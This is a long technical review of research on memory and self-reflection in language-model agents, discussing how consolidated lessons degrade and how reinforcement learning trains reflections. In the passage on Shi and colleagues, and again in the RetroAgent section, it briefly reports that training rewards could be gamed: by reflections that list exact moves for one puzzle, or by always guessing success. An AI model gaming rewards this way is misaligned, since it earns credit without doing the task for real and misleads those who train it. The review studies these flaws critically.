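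Comparing each agent's final score with its score without memory avoids this bias. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended ten points lower, GLM 5.2 ended level, and Claude Sonnet 5 was still eight points ahead. On average, the agents scored slightly lower after 400 steps of experience than they did without memory. These results do not show how well the stronger models that have appeared since would manage a memory.

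The same caution applies to a wider test of seven published memory systems, which also measured the drop from peak performance. The largest drop was 50 points, for ACE on AppWorld with GPT-5.4 mini. With Claude Sonnet 5, ACE dropped only 10 points.

### How correct solutions turn into bad lessons

Zhang and colleagues trace the damage to three causes, one of which is that the model groups unlike episodes together. Each problem in ARC-AGI Stream combines a rule for choosing objects, such as the largest ones or those inside a frame, with a change, such as recolouring or moving them. The 19 problems covered six rules for choosing objects, but after ten passes through them, GPT-5.4's memory contained only one entry. This was a recommendation to treat the largest object as a frame, delete it along with everything outside it, and hollow out whatever was inside.

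The correct rule for a new problem was simply to delete all objects of one colour. GPT-5.4 solved all ten test grids without the memory, but none when it followed the memory entry.

GPT-5.4 can tell the six types of problem apart when it has time. When it could keep episodes unchanged, it collected examples of all six types, but only after seeing 568 problems. When it had to write general lessons after every eight problems, it often merged episodes of different types.

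A second cause is that rewriting removes the conditions under which a lesson holds. After GPT-5-nano had rewritten the ALFWorld memory 200 times, 21 of the memory's 38 entries recommended always lighting the target with the desk lamp, although only 8 of the 48 test tasks involved a lamp. The memory had also lost the useful tip that the agent can cool an object at the fridge without putting it inside.

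An experiment on WebShop shows that a single entry of this kind can substantially hurt performance. One workflow in the memory was to go to the next page of results until a suitable product appeared. It did not specify what counted as suitable or when to stop. When the researchers deleted only this workflow, GPT-5.4 mini completed 14 of 50 purchases perfectly instead of 7, and GPT-5 mini completed 23 instead of 18. GPT-5.4 mini also clicked through to another page 181 times instead of 421. Each version ran only once, but the drop in page clicks is consistent with the workflow having caused needless browsing.

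The third cause is overfitting, in which a lesson fits the episodes it came from too closely. Zhang and colleagues repeatedly gave the model ARC-AGI problems of a single type. It continued to do well on exact repeats, but its performance collapsed on simple variations. In ALFWorld, ACE wrote an entry recommending that the agent put a mug straight into the cabinet after heating it, although other tasks of this type have other destinations, such as a countertop or a shelf. This entry came from a varied set of episodes, so lessons can overfit even when the episodes are not all of one type.

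### How far this reaches Agent S

Agent S stores a separate summary of each subtask and never rewrites it. Knowing which part of an update causes the damage would help in judging how much of it this approach avoids.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on ARC-AGI Stream by restricting what GPT-5.4 could see and change when it updated its memory after each problem. They then measured its accuracy on 50 new problems:

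| What GPT-5.4 could do at each update | Accuracy after 400 problems |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, with the old ones visible | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep every problem with the code that solved it | 76.6% |

Without memory, accuracy was 38.6%. The researchers give error ranges only for the first and last rows, and one problem is worth two points, so small differences in the middle mean little. The overall pattern is still clear, with accuracy lowest when the model could rewrite its lessons and improving greatly when it could not see the old ones either. Old lessons evidently influenced new ones, so mistakes spread.

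The version with hidden lessons is the closest to Agent S, whose evaluator also writes each entry without seeing the others. That version's accuracy of 70.0% is almost the same as the 70.4% that GPT-5.4 achieved when it kept each solution as a description in words. This suggests that writing a separate summary of each episode loses little accuracy. The comparison with Agent S is imperfect because GPT-5.4 had all the lessons in its prompt, while an Agent S worker sees only one.

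Mistakes can still spread in Agent S, as the earlier spreadsheet example showed. But the old entry stays unchanged, and a later worker may retrieve a different entry.

The design also has drawbacks. When GPT-5.4 could not see its old lessons, it could not avoid repeating them. With updates after every eight problems, it accumulated 4.8 times as many entries as when it could see them, and the entries eventually no longer fit in the prompt. Agent S can also accumulate duplicate entries. They don't fill the prompt because it retrieves only the closest match, but a mistake that several workers made has several chances to be that match.

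The table also shows that deleting lessons raised accuracy from 50.0% to 64.0%. Agent S avoids the damage that comes from rewriting, but it never deletes its summaries, so entries that are out of date or were wrong from the start remain.

### Letting the agent choose when to generalise

The simplest remedy is to keep the episodes and make consolidation optional. Zhang and colleagues gave the agent two stores, one for solved problems and one for general lessons. At each step, the agent could keep an episode, delete an entry or turn several episodes into a lesson.

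Given this choice, the agent soon filled the episode store and wrote few lessons. Nearly all the benefit came from the episodes. When the agent could read only the episodes, it did almost as well as with both stores, but with only the lessons it never did better than with no memory. In another version, the agent could keep or delete episodes but not write lessons, and it did at least as well as with both stores.

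The evidence that the agent chooses well is weaker. According to the abstract, agents with a choice were twice as accurate as those that had to consolidate every time. A comparison over ten runs does not support this:

| Problems per update | Must consolidate | May choose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.2% | 49.0% |
| 8 | 47.8% | 39.8% |
| 32 | 59.0% | 55.4% |

Accuracy is again measured after 400 problems. The agent with a choice did better in one case and worse in two. Waiting for more evidence before each update seems to have mattered more than having a choice. But even with 32 problems per update, the agent's accuracy was far below the 76.6% it reached by keeping the solved problems themselves.

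Keeping episodes takes space. In the tests of prompt length, 400 solved problems took up about 250,000 tokens, and the agent would have to read them again for every task. Desktop trajectories with screenshots would be much longer. This remedy therefore only postpones the need to select or compress episodes. (A later section covers attempts to train models to consolidate better.)

### Linking each lesson to its evidence

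Another option is to keep the lessons but have the agent rely on them less. Zhang and colleagues used a program to search for a better prompt for an agent with a damaged memory. The best prompt it found instructed the model to treat each lesson as a tentative hint and to ignore it if the examples suggested otherwise. Accuracy rose from 47.9% to 66.3%. But relying less on every lesson also reduces the benefit of good ones, and the agent still can't tell which ones are good.

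*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent check its stored lessons against their sources. The system, WikiTrace, stores up to three short lessons from each past attempt and links each lesson to the full trajectory and to a model's explanation of why the attempt succeeded or failed. The agent starts every task with all the lessons in its prompt. The prompt also includes instructions to open a lesson's source before acting if the lesson lacks detail, contradicts another or comes from a failed attempt, and to open the source when an action fails.

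One example again involves the ALFWorld lamp. ExpeL, a system that keeps editing a list of rules, had stored the rule that a lamp task is complete once the object is next to the lit lamp. The trajectory behind the rule showed that this was false, but an agent that saw only the rule followed it and failed a task it could otherwise solve.

The researchers tested WikiTrace on eight sets of tasks from five benchmarks, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and three trials each:

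| Memory | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 79.5 |
| ExpeL | 80.3 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 81.6 |
| ReasoningBank | 81.7 |
| WikiTrace's lessons without the sources | 87.0 |
| WikiTrace | 90.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the lessons, which a model wrote separately for each attempt and never revised. This is further evidence that storing separate entries, as Agent S does, can work well. But the lessons also had a fixed format and were all in the prompt, so the comparison with the other systems does not isolate the effect of leaving them unrevised.

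Access to the sources added 3.2 points. Among tasks the agent usually solved without memory, it failed 6.5% when given the lessons alone and 4.5% when it could also see the sources. With no memory, it failed 9.7% of these tasks when it tried them again, so even the lessons alone made it more reliable.

Lee and colleagues attribute the additional benefit to the sources, but some of it may have come from the instructions, since only the full system's prompt told the agent when to check a lesson. In the text-based games, the full system scored 0.6 to 12.4 points higher than the lessons alone even in attempts where the agent never opened a source. The instruction may have made the agent more selective. The lead was larger when the agent opened a source, which it did in 44% of attempts on hard tasks and 22% on easy ones.

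They also used a model to examine 355 cases in which an agent with one of the five memories failed a task that it had solved three times without memory. The agent had followed a memory entry in 52% of them. The entry was wrong in 70 of these cases. The agent applied a valid entry to the wrong situation in 41, misused a valid entry in 45, and followed an entry less suitable than another one in the memory in 28. Opening the source can reveal that an entry is wrong or does not apply, but it is less likely to help an agent that misunderstands a good entry.

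WikiTrace costs only 1.17 times as much per task as the same lessons without sources. A bigger limitation is that each memory came from only 38 to 54 attempts, and all the lessons had to fit in the prompt. An agent with thousands of lessons would again face the old retrieval problem of finding the relevant ones. WikiTrace's memory is also read-only, so if an agent uses the link to discover that a lesson is wrong, the next agent still starts with the same wrong lesson.

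### Showing a weaker model less

*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) reports on IBM's use of a memory of this kind in its products. A model extracts one to three lessons from each attempt. It then merges lessons only if following one would amount to following the other, and each resulting guideline records how many lessons support it. With DeepSeek-V3.2, 147 attempts produced 290 lessons, which were reduced to 191 guidelines, 144 of which each came from a single lesson.

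The best number of guidelines depended on the model. The table shows success rates on 168 AppWorld tasks, with the number of guidelines in brackets:

| Model | No memory | Small selection | All guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8% | 83.9% (19) | 89.3% (191) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.8% | 88.4% (29) | 93.2% (164) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9% | 55.4% (about 29) | 51.2% (199) |

GLM-5.3-Flash ran in CUGA, IBM's agent, and the other models ran in a simpler agent. The stronger models did best with all the guidelines. The weaker gpt-oss-120b did better with a core of widely supported guidelines plus a few others the system chose for each task.

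The finding about weak models depends mostly on gpt-oss-120b. Its advantage with the smaller selection was seven tasks, and Jayaram and colleagues treat differences below about five as noise. They also compared the configurations on the test tasks themselves, which favours any configuration that happened to do well on those tasks. Another fairly weak model, Gemma-4-31B, gained almost nothing from its full set and did worse with a very small one. Testing how much memory a model can use is therefore sensible, but the study does not show that weaker models always need less.

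Selection also saves tokens. The full set raised gpt-oss-120b's token use by about half, while the smaller selection raised it by only about 5%. DeepSeek-V3.2 used 78% more tokens per task with the full set than with no memory.

An earlier version merged DeepSeek's lessons into 12 rules, which raised success by only 2.9 points instead of 9.5. Much of the value lay in lessons that had come up only once, and a model discarded these when it was asked for a few general rules. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' warning about aggressive consolidation. Careful merging did much better, but the IBM team consolidated a fixed set of lessons before the test, so the result does not show whether the guidelines would survive hundreds of further updates.

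The number of lessons supporting a guideline did not reliably indicate whether it was correct. One popular guideline was to request pages of an app's list until one contained fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed the limit was 20, but the default was 5, so when it received five items, it concluded that it had reached the end and missed the rest. A person had to rewrite the guideline so that the agent set the limit itself and continued until a page came back empty.

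Several attempts can lead to the same wrong lesson, so counting the attempts that support a lesson does not reveal the error. The system has no signal that a guideline is outdated, contradicted or harmful. Jayaram and colleagues would not let such a memory run unattended without that signal.

In an early test with CUGA, the project's team found no significant effect, but later discovered that the agent had never written anything to its memory. The failure had not raised an error, and the team now recommends checking that the number of stored entries grows.

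### Learning which memories deserve retrieval

A remaining option is to let results decide which entries the agent sees. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, give every memory a value $Q$, an estimate of how well tasks turn out when the agent uses it. After a task with reward $r$, the system updates each memory that was in the prompt:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r - Q_{\text{old}})$$

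If $\alpha$ is 0.2 and a memory has a value of 0.5, a success with reward 1 raises that value to 0.6 and a failure with reward 0 lowers it to 0.4, without changing the model.

For a new task, the system first selects memories whose descriptions are similar enough, then ranks them by

$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,\widehat{\text{sim}} + \lambda\,\widehat{Q}$$

where the hats mean that the system puts similarity and value on a common scale. The best results came with $\lambda = 0.5$, which gives them equal weight. With similarity alone, the agent kept retrieving memories that looked relevant but did not help. With value alone, it retrieved memories that had little to do with the task. Like the values in CHIME, these can push a misleading note down the ranking only if something reports the bad results.

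MemRL keeps a separate entry for each attempt, so it avoids the damage from rewriting. Tests covered programming, operating-system and database tasks, ALFWorld and Humanity's Last Exam. Over ten rounds through the same tasks, the agent solved an average of 79.8% at least once, compared with 74.3% for ten attempts without memory and 63.1% for a single attempt. Most of the improvement over a single attempt therefore came from repeated attempts, not memory.

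New tasks are a better test. With its memory frozen and the exam questions excluded, MemRL averaged 79.4% on them, compared with 76.5% for a memory that retrieved by similarity alone and 70.9% with no memory. The learned values may have added about three points, but the two memories also differed in other ways. On programming tasks, MemRL reached 50.8%, compared with 48.5% with no memory.

The values predicted success. Tasks whose memories had the lowest values succeeded 21.5% of the time, compared with 88.1% for those with the highest. But this does not prove that the memories caused the difference, because an entry that the agent mostly retrieves for easy tasks will acquire a high value even if it contributes nothing.

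When the agent reads several memories at once, it is also unclear which of them helped, because all of them receive the same reward. A useless entry gains value whenever it is read alongside a good one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. They also found that learning across tasks helped little when the tasks had little in common. On Humanity's Last Exam, an agent that learned only from its earlier attempts at the same question did just as well as one that learned across questions.

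Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as Belief*, object that a single value ignores context, since a method that works on a small problem may fail on a large one. They also point out that a plain success rate does not distinguish one success in one attempt from 97 in 100. The second criticism applies only partly to MemRL, because one success moves its value only a little. But a value of 0.6 could still come from either one lucky success or a long mixed record.

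The BEAM system estimates a range of plausible values for each memory in the context of the current task. To find out what each memory contributed, it runs the task again without that memory and compares the results. If the agent succeeds with all its memories but fails when one is missing, that memory gets credit. This is a much more direct test than a shared reward, but with five memories it takes six runs instead of one. It also requires a task that the agent can safely repeat. If the task includes sending a spreadsheet to an accountant, for example, each rerun would send it again.

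## Experiments that train models to write and use reflections

Most of the agents described so far do not update the model's parameters. If the model tends to misread its failures, it will keep doing so, because nothing makes helpful reflections more likely than useless ones. Reinforcement learning can make helpful reflections more likely if it rewards the reflections themselves.

### How a reflection earns a reward

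Suppose an agent fails a task and scores 0. A model writes a reflection, the agent tries again with this text in its prompt, and it scores 1. Training can then credit the text between the two attempts with the difference:

$$r = G_2 - G_1 = 1 - 0 = 1$$

If the second attempt had failed too, the reflection would have earned nothing. On WebShop, a reflection that took the agent from 0.75 to 0.5 would earn −0.25. The policy-gradient update from the first section then works as before, with the reflection $y$ in place of an action:

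$$\phi \leftarrow \phi + \alpha\,(G_2 - G_1)\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(y \mid \tau_1)$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the parameters of the model that wrote the reflection, and $\tau_1$ is the first attempt. This setup gives the reflection a reward, whereas Agent S used the text in place of a reward.

Second attempts also succeed by luck. In the HotpotQA experiment by Bai and colleagues, the agent without reflections answered 36% of the questions correctly on its first attempt and 50% after its retries. If reflections were rewarded whenever a retry succeeded, a blank reflection would have earned full credit for the 14 questions the agent got right only after retrying.

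A common remedy is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the training algorithm in most of the experiments below. It samples several outputs for the same situation and compares each one's score with the group's average. If four reflections on one failure lead to scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so the first gets a credit of 0.75 and the others get −0.25 each, before rescaling. If all four lead to success, none gets any credit, which is sensible because the retry would probably have succeeded anyway.

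### Retroformer

Yao, Heinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Retroformer*, used the difference in score between two attempts as a reward. They had no access to the parameters of the actor, GPT-3 or GPT-4, so they treated it as part of the environment and trained a separate model with 7 billion parameters, LongChat, to write the reflections. They adjusted at most 2.25 million parameters. To reduce the effect of chance on the reward, they set the actor's temperature to zero, which makes its responses nearly repeatable.

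In one example, the question asked for a Teen Titans spin-off series. The agent answered with both "Teen Titans" and "Teen Titans Go!", although only the second is a spin-off. An untrained model's reflection mostly repeated the searches the agent had already made, while the trained model's reflection pointed the agent back to the word "spin-off" in the question.

The table shows success rates with GPT-3 as the actor:

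| Benchmark | No retries | Reflexion, 1 retry / 4 retries | Retroformer, 1 retry / 4 retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 34% | 42% / 50% | 48% / 54% |
| ALFWorld | 63% | 77% / 84% | 98% / 100% |
| WebShop | 33% | 35% / 35% | 34% / 36% |

The paper's headline gains of 18, 36 and 4 points include the effect of retrying. After four retries, the gains over Reflexion are 4, 16 and 1 points. Only the 16-point gain, on ALFWorld, is large, and training may not explain all of it. During the tests, the system wrote several reflections at a time and a reward model picked the most promising one, while Reflexion used whatever its model wrote. The main results also don't include a version of the system that uses the untrained LongChat.

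Later work trained the actor as well. Feng, Lan and colleagues optimise planning and self-reflection together in *Improving Retrospective Language Agents via Joint Policy Gradient Optimization*.

### Training that keeps the improvement

A Retroformer agent still needs a reflection every time it fails. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, use reflections during training so that the finished model can act without them. One model does everything:

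1. It attempts the task and receives a reward, along with written feedback such as a message that it fell into a hole.
2. If the reward is below 1, it writes a reflection. A memory supplies an earlier reflection that led to success.
3. It attempts the task again with the new reflection in its prompt. The reflection earns the same reward as this second attempt.
4. The algorithm updates the model on both attempts and on the reflection.
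5. If the second attempt earned a reward, the model also learns to reproduce it from the task alone.

The last step minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(r_2 > 0)\,\log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)\big]$$

where $x$ is the task, $y_2$ the second attempt and $r_2$ its reward. The reflection is missing from the condition on purpose. The model learns to do unprompted what it first managed only with advice.

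Shi and colleagues tested this on two grid puzzles and on HotpotQA with a search tool. In FrozenLake, the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole, and in Sokoban it has to push a box onto a target. The model received no rules, and letters stood for the objects, so it had to learn from experience that "C" was a hole in one game and a target in the other. Ordinary reinforcement learning used ten attempts per task, while the new method used four first attempts and up to four second attempts, so that both required similar amounts of compute.

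| Task and model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Full method | Without memory | Without reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, Qwen3-4B | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| FrozenLake, Olmo-3-7B | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA, Olmo-3-7B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Sokoban, Olmo-3-7B | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

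(The figures are average rewards, with a maximum of 1.)

The version without reflection is a much better control than most in the earlier sections. It still made a second attempt, with the full record of the first in its prompt and a general instruction to improve, and it still learned from its successes. On Sokoban with Qwen, this version reached 0.59, so about two thirds of the rise from 0.06 to 0.87 came without reflection, and the reflections added the remaining 0.28. Across the six rows, removing the reflections lowered the score by 0.17 on average, while removing the memory lowered it by less than 0.02.

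*Agent Reinforcement Learning via Pivotal-Aware Self-Feedback Retry* (2026) describes a method in which the agent returns to the turn where things went wrong and tries again from there.

Without reflections, the method's results fell to about the level of GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that gives separate credit to individual steps. On Minesweeper, the version without reflections scored 50.5% and GiGPO scored 48.4%, while a version that kept the reflections but always restarted from the beginning scored 61.5%. On ALFWorld, though, the version with reflections did no better than the one without.

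Shi and colleagues see a danger in the memory. Olmo did slightly better on Sokoban without it, and they suggest that a model that reflects poorly may store wrong reflections early on and then have trouble recovering from them. The explanation is plausible, but a difference of 0.04 on 100 test puzzles is weak evidence for it.

They also found that the reward could encourage reflections that helped only with the current puzzle. In early experiments, the model also reflected on its successes and sometimes wrote such shortcuts. For example, a list of the exact moves for one map would guarantee a successful second attempt and earn the full reward without teaching anything about other maps. Restricting reflection to failures made training more stable, but the incentive remains because a reflection on a failure can contain the same list.

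*Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL* (2026) makes the related criticism that the method absorbs corrections one episode at a time and does not look for structure shared by many episodes. *ECOS* (2026), another training method, tries to improve the reflections through their prompt, which forbids the model to call an action necessary merely because it came before a success.

### A number and a lesson from the same analysis

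In *RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the model analyses each finished episode. It estimates how much of the task the agent completed, guesses whether the agent succeeded, and writes a lesson. The estimate becomes a numerical reward, and the lesson goes into a memory.

The numerical reward is

$$R_{\text{progress}} = \max(0,\; p - b)$$

where $p$ is the estimated progress, from 0 to 1, and $b$ is the agent's best average success rate on this task so far. After each round of attempts with average success $\bar{s}$, the system raises the bar if necessary:

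$$b_{\text{new}} = \max(b_{\text{old}},\; \bar{s})$$

Suppose the agent has never succeeded in more than a quarter of its attempts at a shopping task, so $b = 0.25$. If it finds the right product but buys the wrong size, and the model scores its progress at 0.6, the failed attempt gets a reward of $0.6 - 0.25 = 0.35$. Once the agent succeeds three times out of four, the same partial progress gets no reward. The formula compares progress within one attempt to the success rate across many, which are different quantities, but it does reward promising failures early and stop doing so later.

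The system ranks lessons much as MemRL ranks memories, by similarity and a learned value $u$, but adds a further term:

$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,\text{sim} + \lambda\left(u + \sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}\right)$$

where $n$ counts how often the system has retrieved this lesson and $N$ counts all retrievals. The square root is a bonus for neglected lessons. After 100 retrievals, it is 0.43 for a lesson used 25 times and 1.07 for one used four times. A fairly new lesson of average value can therefore outrank an equally similar one that has always led to success.

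During training, half the attempts at each task read lessons and half do not. The table shows success rates with Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over three runs:

| Training method | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | Minesweeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.3% | 66.9% | 11.2% | 39.3% |
| GiGPO | 90.8% | 72.8% | 21.9% | 41.1% |
| RetroAgent, reflection not trained | 91.7% | 78.9% | 32.6% | 47.9% |
| RetroAgent, reflection trained | 95.6% | 82.3% | 38.3% | 48.2% |

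Training the reflection helped on all four benchmarks here. With Llama 3.1 8B, it helped on WebShop and Minesweeper but lowered success on Sokoban from 39.1% to 24.5%.

The ablations on WebShop allow a direct comparison of numerical and written feedback:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.9% |
| GRPO with discounted rewards | 74.7% |
| With the progress reward | 79.7% |
| With the lessons | 78.6% |
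| With both, reflection not trained | 78.9% |
| With both, reflection trained | 82.3% |

More than half of RetroAgent's 15-point lead over GRPO comes from a change in how the algorithm adds up rewards over an episode, which has nothing to do with reflection. Measured from the second row, which accounts for that change, the numeric score added 5.0 points and the written lessons added 3.9. With three runs each, that difference is too small to rank them. Combining them helped only when the model also learned to reflect. The score is not independent of the lesson, since the same language model writes both in the same analysis.

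The lessons also needed the right retrieval rule to help. When the system chose them by similarity alone, success fell to 70.1%, below the version with no lessons. Adding the learned values but not the bonus gave 69.5%. Both results varied widely between runs, but they agree with the earlier evidence that relevant-looking notes can hurt performance.

RetroAgent assigns credit to its lessons differently from Retroformer. The trained version gets a reward when it correctly guesses whether an episode succeeded, and this reward applies to the whole analysis, so a useless lesson gets full credit if it accompanies a correct guess. The formula also multiplies the reward by the environment's score. If failures score 0, the model gets no reward for recognising one, and always guessing success would earn as much as judging perfectly. In practice, the trained version's guesses stayed accurate during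 training, while the untrained version's got worse. When the trained model could compare each episode with a contrasting one, its guesses improved, but the agent's success rate fell from 82.3% to 77.1%.

In the untrained version, adding a contrasting episode did reduce invented details in the lessons. When the model saw a single episode, GPT-4o found invented details in 15.1% of lessons about successes and 8.8% of lessons about failures. When the model saw one successful and one failed episode together, the shares fell to 11.9% and 3.8%. These estimates come from another model rather than a human audit, but they suggest that lessons about successes deserve at least as much suspicion as lessons about failures.

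### Training the model that consolidates

Untrained models can damage a memory by rewriting it, as the previous section described. *Auto-Dreamer* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to do the rewriting. While the agent works, an ordinary model adds notes after each task and never revises them. Every eight or ten tasks, the trained consolidator takes the new notes and any old ones the agent has recently retrieved, looks up the original trajectories where necessary, and writes a new set of notes to replace them. The replaced notes are deleted, so their information is kept only if the consolidator writes it down again.

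A set of notes $S$ earns

$$r = U(S) + \alpha\,\big(U(S) - \mathbb{E}[U(\tilde{S})]\big)$$

where $U(S)$ is the average result when an agent uses the notes on other tasks, and $\tilde{S}$ is the same set with some notes removed at random. If the agent averages 0.60 with all the notes and 0.45 with some missing, the second term is 0.15 times its weight $\alpha$. If the notes mostly repeat each other, removing a few might lower the average only to 0.59, so the term nearly vanishes. If some notes do harm, it can become negative. The consolidator therefore learns to avoid both duplicates and bad advice without anyone labelling them.

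Ye and colleagues trained the consolidator only on ScienceWorld. They then tested it with memories that started empty and grew as the agent worked:

| Memory | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 30.8% | 44.6% |
| Reflexion | 29.6% | 49.2% | 46.4% |
| Best of the other baselines | 34.1% | 58.4% | 52.0% |
| Auto-Dreamer before training | 31.4% | 59.2% | 46.6% |
| Auto-Dreamer | 41.1% | 60.2% | 52.3% |

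(WebArena consists of tasks on simulated websites.)

Training added 9.7 points on ScienceWorld and 5.7 on WebArena, but only 1.0 on ALFWorld. The final ScienceWorld memory had about 7,000 tokens, compared with 50,000 for Reflexion. Most of this reduction came from the replacement rule, since the untrained version's memory was just as small.

In one task, the agent had to put a living thing in the red box in the kitchen. It failed when using the original notes, which came from other tasks and recommended a blue box in the living room or a green one in the bathroom. The consolidated notes said to use whichever box the task named, and that living things were usually outside or in the greenhouse. Using these notes, the agent fetched a cherry tree and succeeded.

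The same tendency to generalise hurt performance on ALFWorld's lamp tasks. The untrained consolidator kept the location of an alarm clock and a desk lamp, while the trained one replaced that detail with general steps for examining an object. The agent then searched the wrong desk. Without the lamp tasks, training would have added 4.9 points on ALFWorld instead of 1.0.

This is good evidence that training can improve consolidation, but it does not show whether agents should consolidate at all. None of the ten baselines simply kept the past episodes, which was the control that did so well in Zhang and colleagues' experiments on faulty memories.

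### Reflection that decides when a subgoal ends

In Agent S, the worker decides when a subtask is done but hasn't been trained to judge this well. In *HIPIF*, Diao, Lu and colleagues (2026) train a single model that sets its own subgoals and reflects after every action on whether the current one is complete. If it is, the system shortens the record of that subgoal to one line and the model proposes the next subgoal. If not, the model reflects on what to do instead. Training adjusts the reflections together with the actions they lead to, without rewarding them separately, and penalises clear errors such as repeating an action that had no effect.

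With reflections, a 3B model's success rate on ScienceWorld was 64.8%, compared with 49.2% without them. On VirtualHome, a household simulation, it was 63.3% with reflections and 53.9% without. On ALFWorld, the published averages are 96.1% with reflections and 87.8% without, but the results for the separate task types suggest that the second figure should be about 82%. Removing reflections lowered a 7B model's success rate by less, between 5 and 8 points on each benchmark.

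One task was to put two rolls of toilet paper in a toilet. After placing the first roll, the version without reflections tried to place the second before finding it. The full version identified that the search was unfinished and kept looking.

### Whether a trained agent still needs the text

If training moves lessons into the parameters, the agent should lose little when its memory is removed. Zhang and colleagues tested this by switching off retrieval in RetroAgent after training. On WebShop, the version with untrained reflection fell from 78.9% to 76.8%, and the version with trained reflection fell from 82.3% to 77.1%. They call these drops minor and conclude that the model has largely absorbed the feedback. But the trained version beats GRPO with discounted rewards by 7.6 points with retrieval and by only 2.4 without it, so most of the gain from reflection still seems to depend on retrieving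 the written lessons. The difference disappears after three attempts at each task, but by then even plain GRPO solves 97% of the tasks.

The results of Shi and colleagues more clearly suggest that the gains come from the trained parameters, because their models kept large gains at test time without any reflections to read.

Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, train a model only on its reflections. The model attempts a programming task, writes an explanation of what happened, and learns to predict the words of that explanation. It isn't trained to imitate its actions or to maximize a numerical reward, and it isn't given stored text in later attempts. With Qwen3.5-4B, success on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, rose from 44.2% to 49.2%. GRPO reached 48.0% and took longer. On the harder SWE-bench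 Pro, success rose from 23.9% to either 26.8% or 29.0%; the paper gives both figures.

Light and colleagues offer some evidence of how learning to explain changes what a model does. They had GPT-6 Astra label the turns in old attempts as correct or incorrect. After training on explanations, 32% of the correct turns had become more probable, compared with 21% of the incorrect ones. After GRPO, the shares were 44% and 45%. Training on explanations seems to have separated good steps from bad ones, which GRPO's single reward for the whole attempt did not do. The content of the explanations also mattered, since later attempts took 13% fewer turns when the prompt asked how the model could have solved a task more directly.

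The claim that the method can teach tasks the model previously could not do is weaker. On two tasks that the model had failed 64 times out of 64, its success rates rose to 1.75% and 3.29%. A model that already had those success rates would still fail 64 times in a row about 32% and 12% of the time, respectively, so the original model may have had some chance of success before training.

Training can teach a model to check a table for filters before adding up its values, but the model still needs a memory for facts that change, such as where this month's receipts are.

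### How far the gains carry

The evidence for transfer is uneven because the studies tested different kinds of "unseen" tasks. Shi and colleagues used new puzzles from the same generator as the training puzzles. RetroAgent solved 92.9% of ALFWorld tasks in unfamiliar rooms on the first attempt, but the task types were the same as in training. Auto-Dreamer was tested in two environments entirely different from those used in training, where training brought gains of 1.0 to 5.7 points.

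Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026), in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, trained a model, the reflector, to write advice for unfamiliar types of task. The reflector reads three or five attempts by a frozen actor and rewrites the actor's instructions. During training, the reward for the new instructions is the actor's average reward when it repeats the same tasks. The test uses types of task that never appeared in training. The ALFWorld reflector's training included no tasks that involved cooling something, but after reading failed attempts, it advised the actor to look for a fridge.

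The trained reflector beat the untrained one in 11 of 12 comparisons on ALFWorld and MiniHack, a set of small grid games. Its average lead across all twelve was about six points. After reading three attempts, the untrained reflector raised success on the cooling tasks from 13.3% with the original instructions to 42.4%, and the trained one raised it to 49.2%. The comparison with the original instructions somewhat favors the reflectors, because Shalev and colleagues reported the best of ten rewrites and chose it on the same tasks they used for scoring. Both reflectors had this advantage, so the comparison between them is fairer.

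Shalev and colleagues then used reflectors trained on MiniHack to write advice for ALFWorld. The reflector trained on batches of five attempts beat the untrained model on four of six task types and did worse on the other two. The reflector trained on batches of three did worse than the untrained model on all six. The researchers attribute this to a sparser training signal, since a small batch of hard tasks often contains no success to reward.
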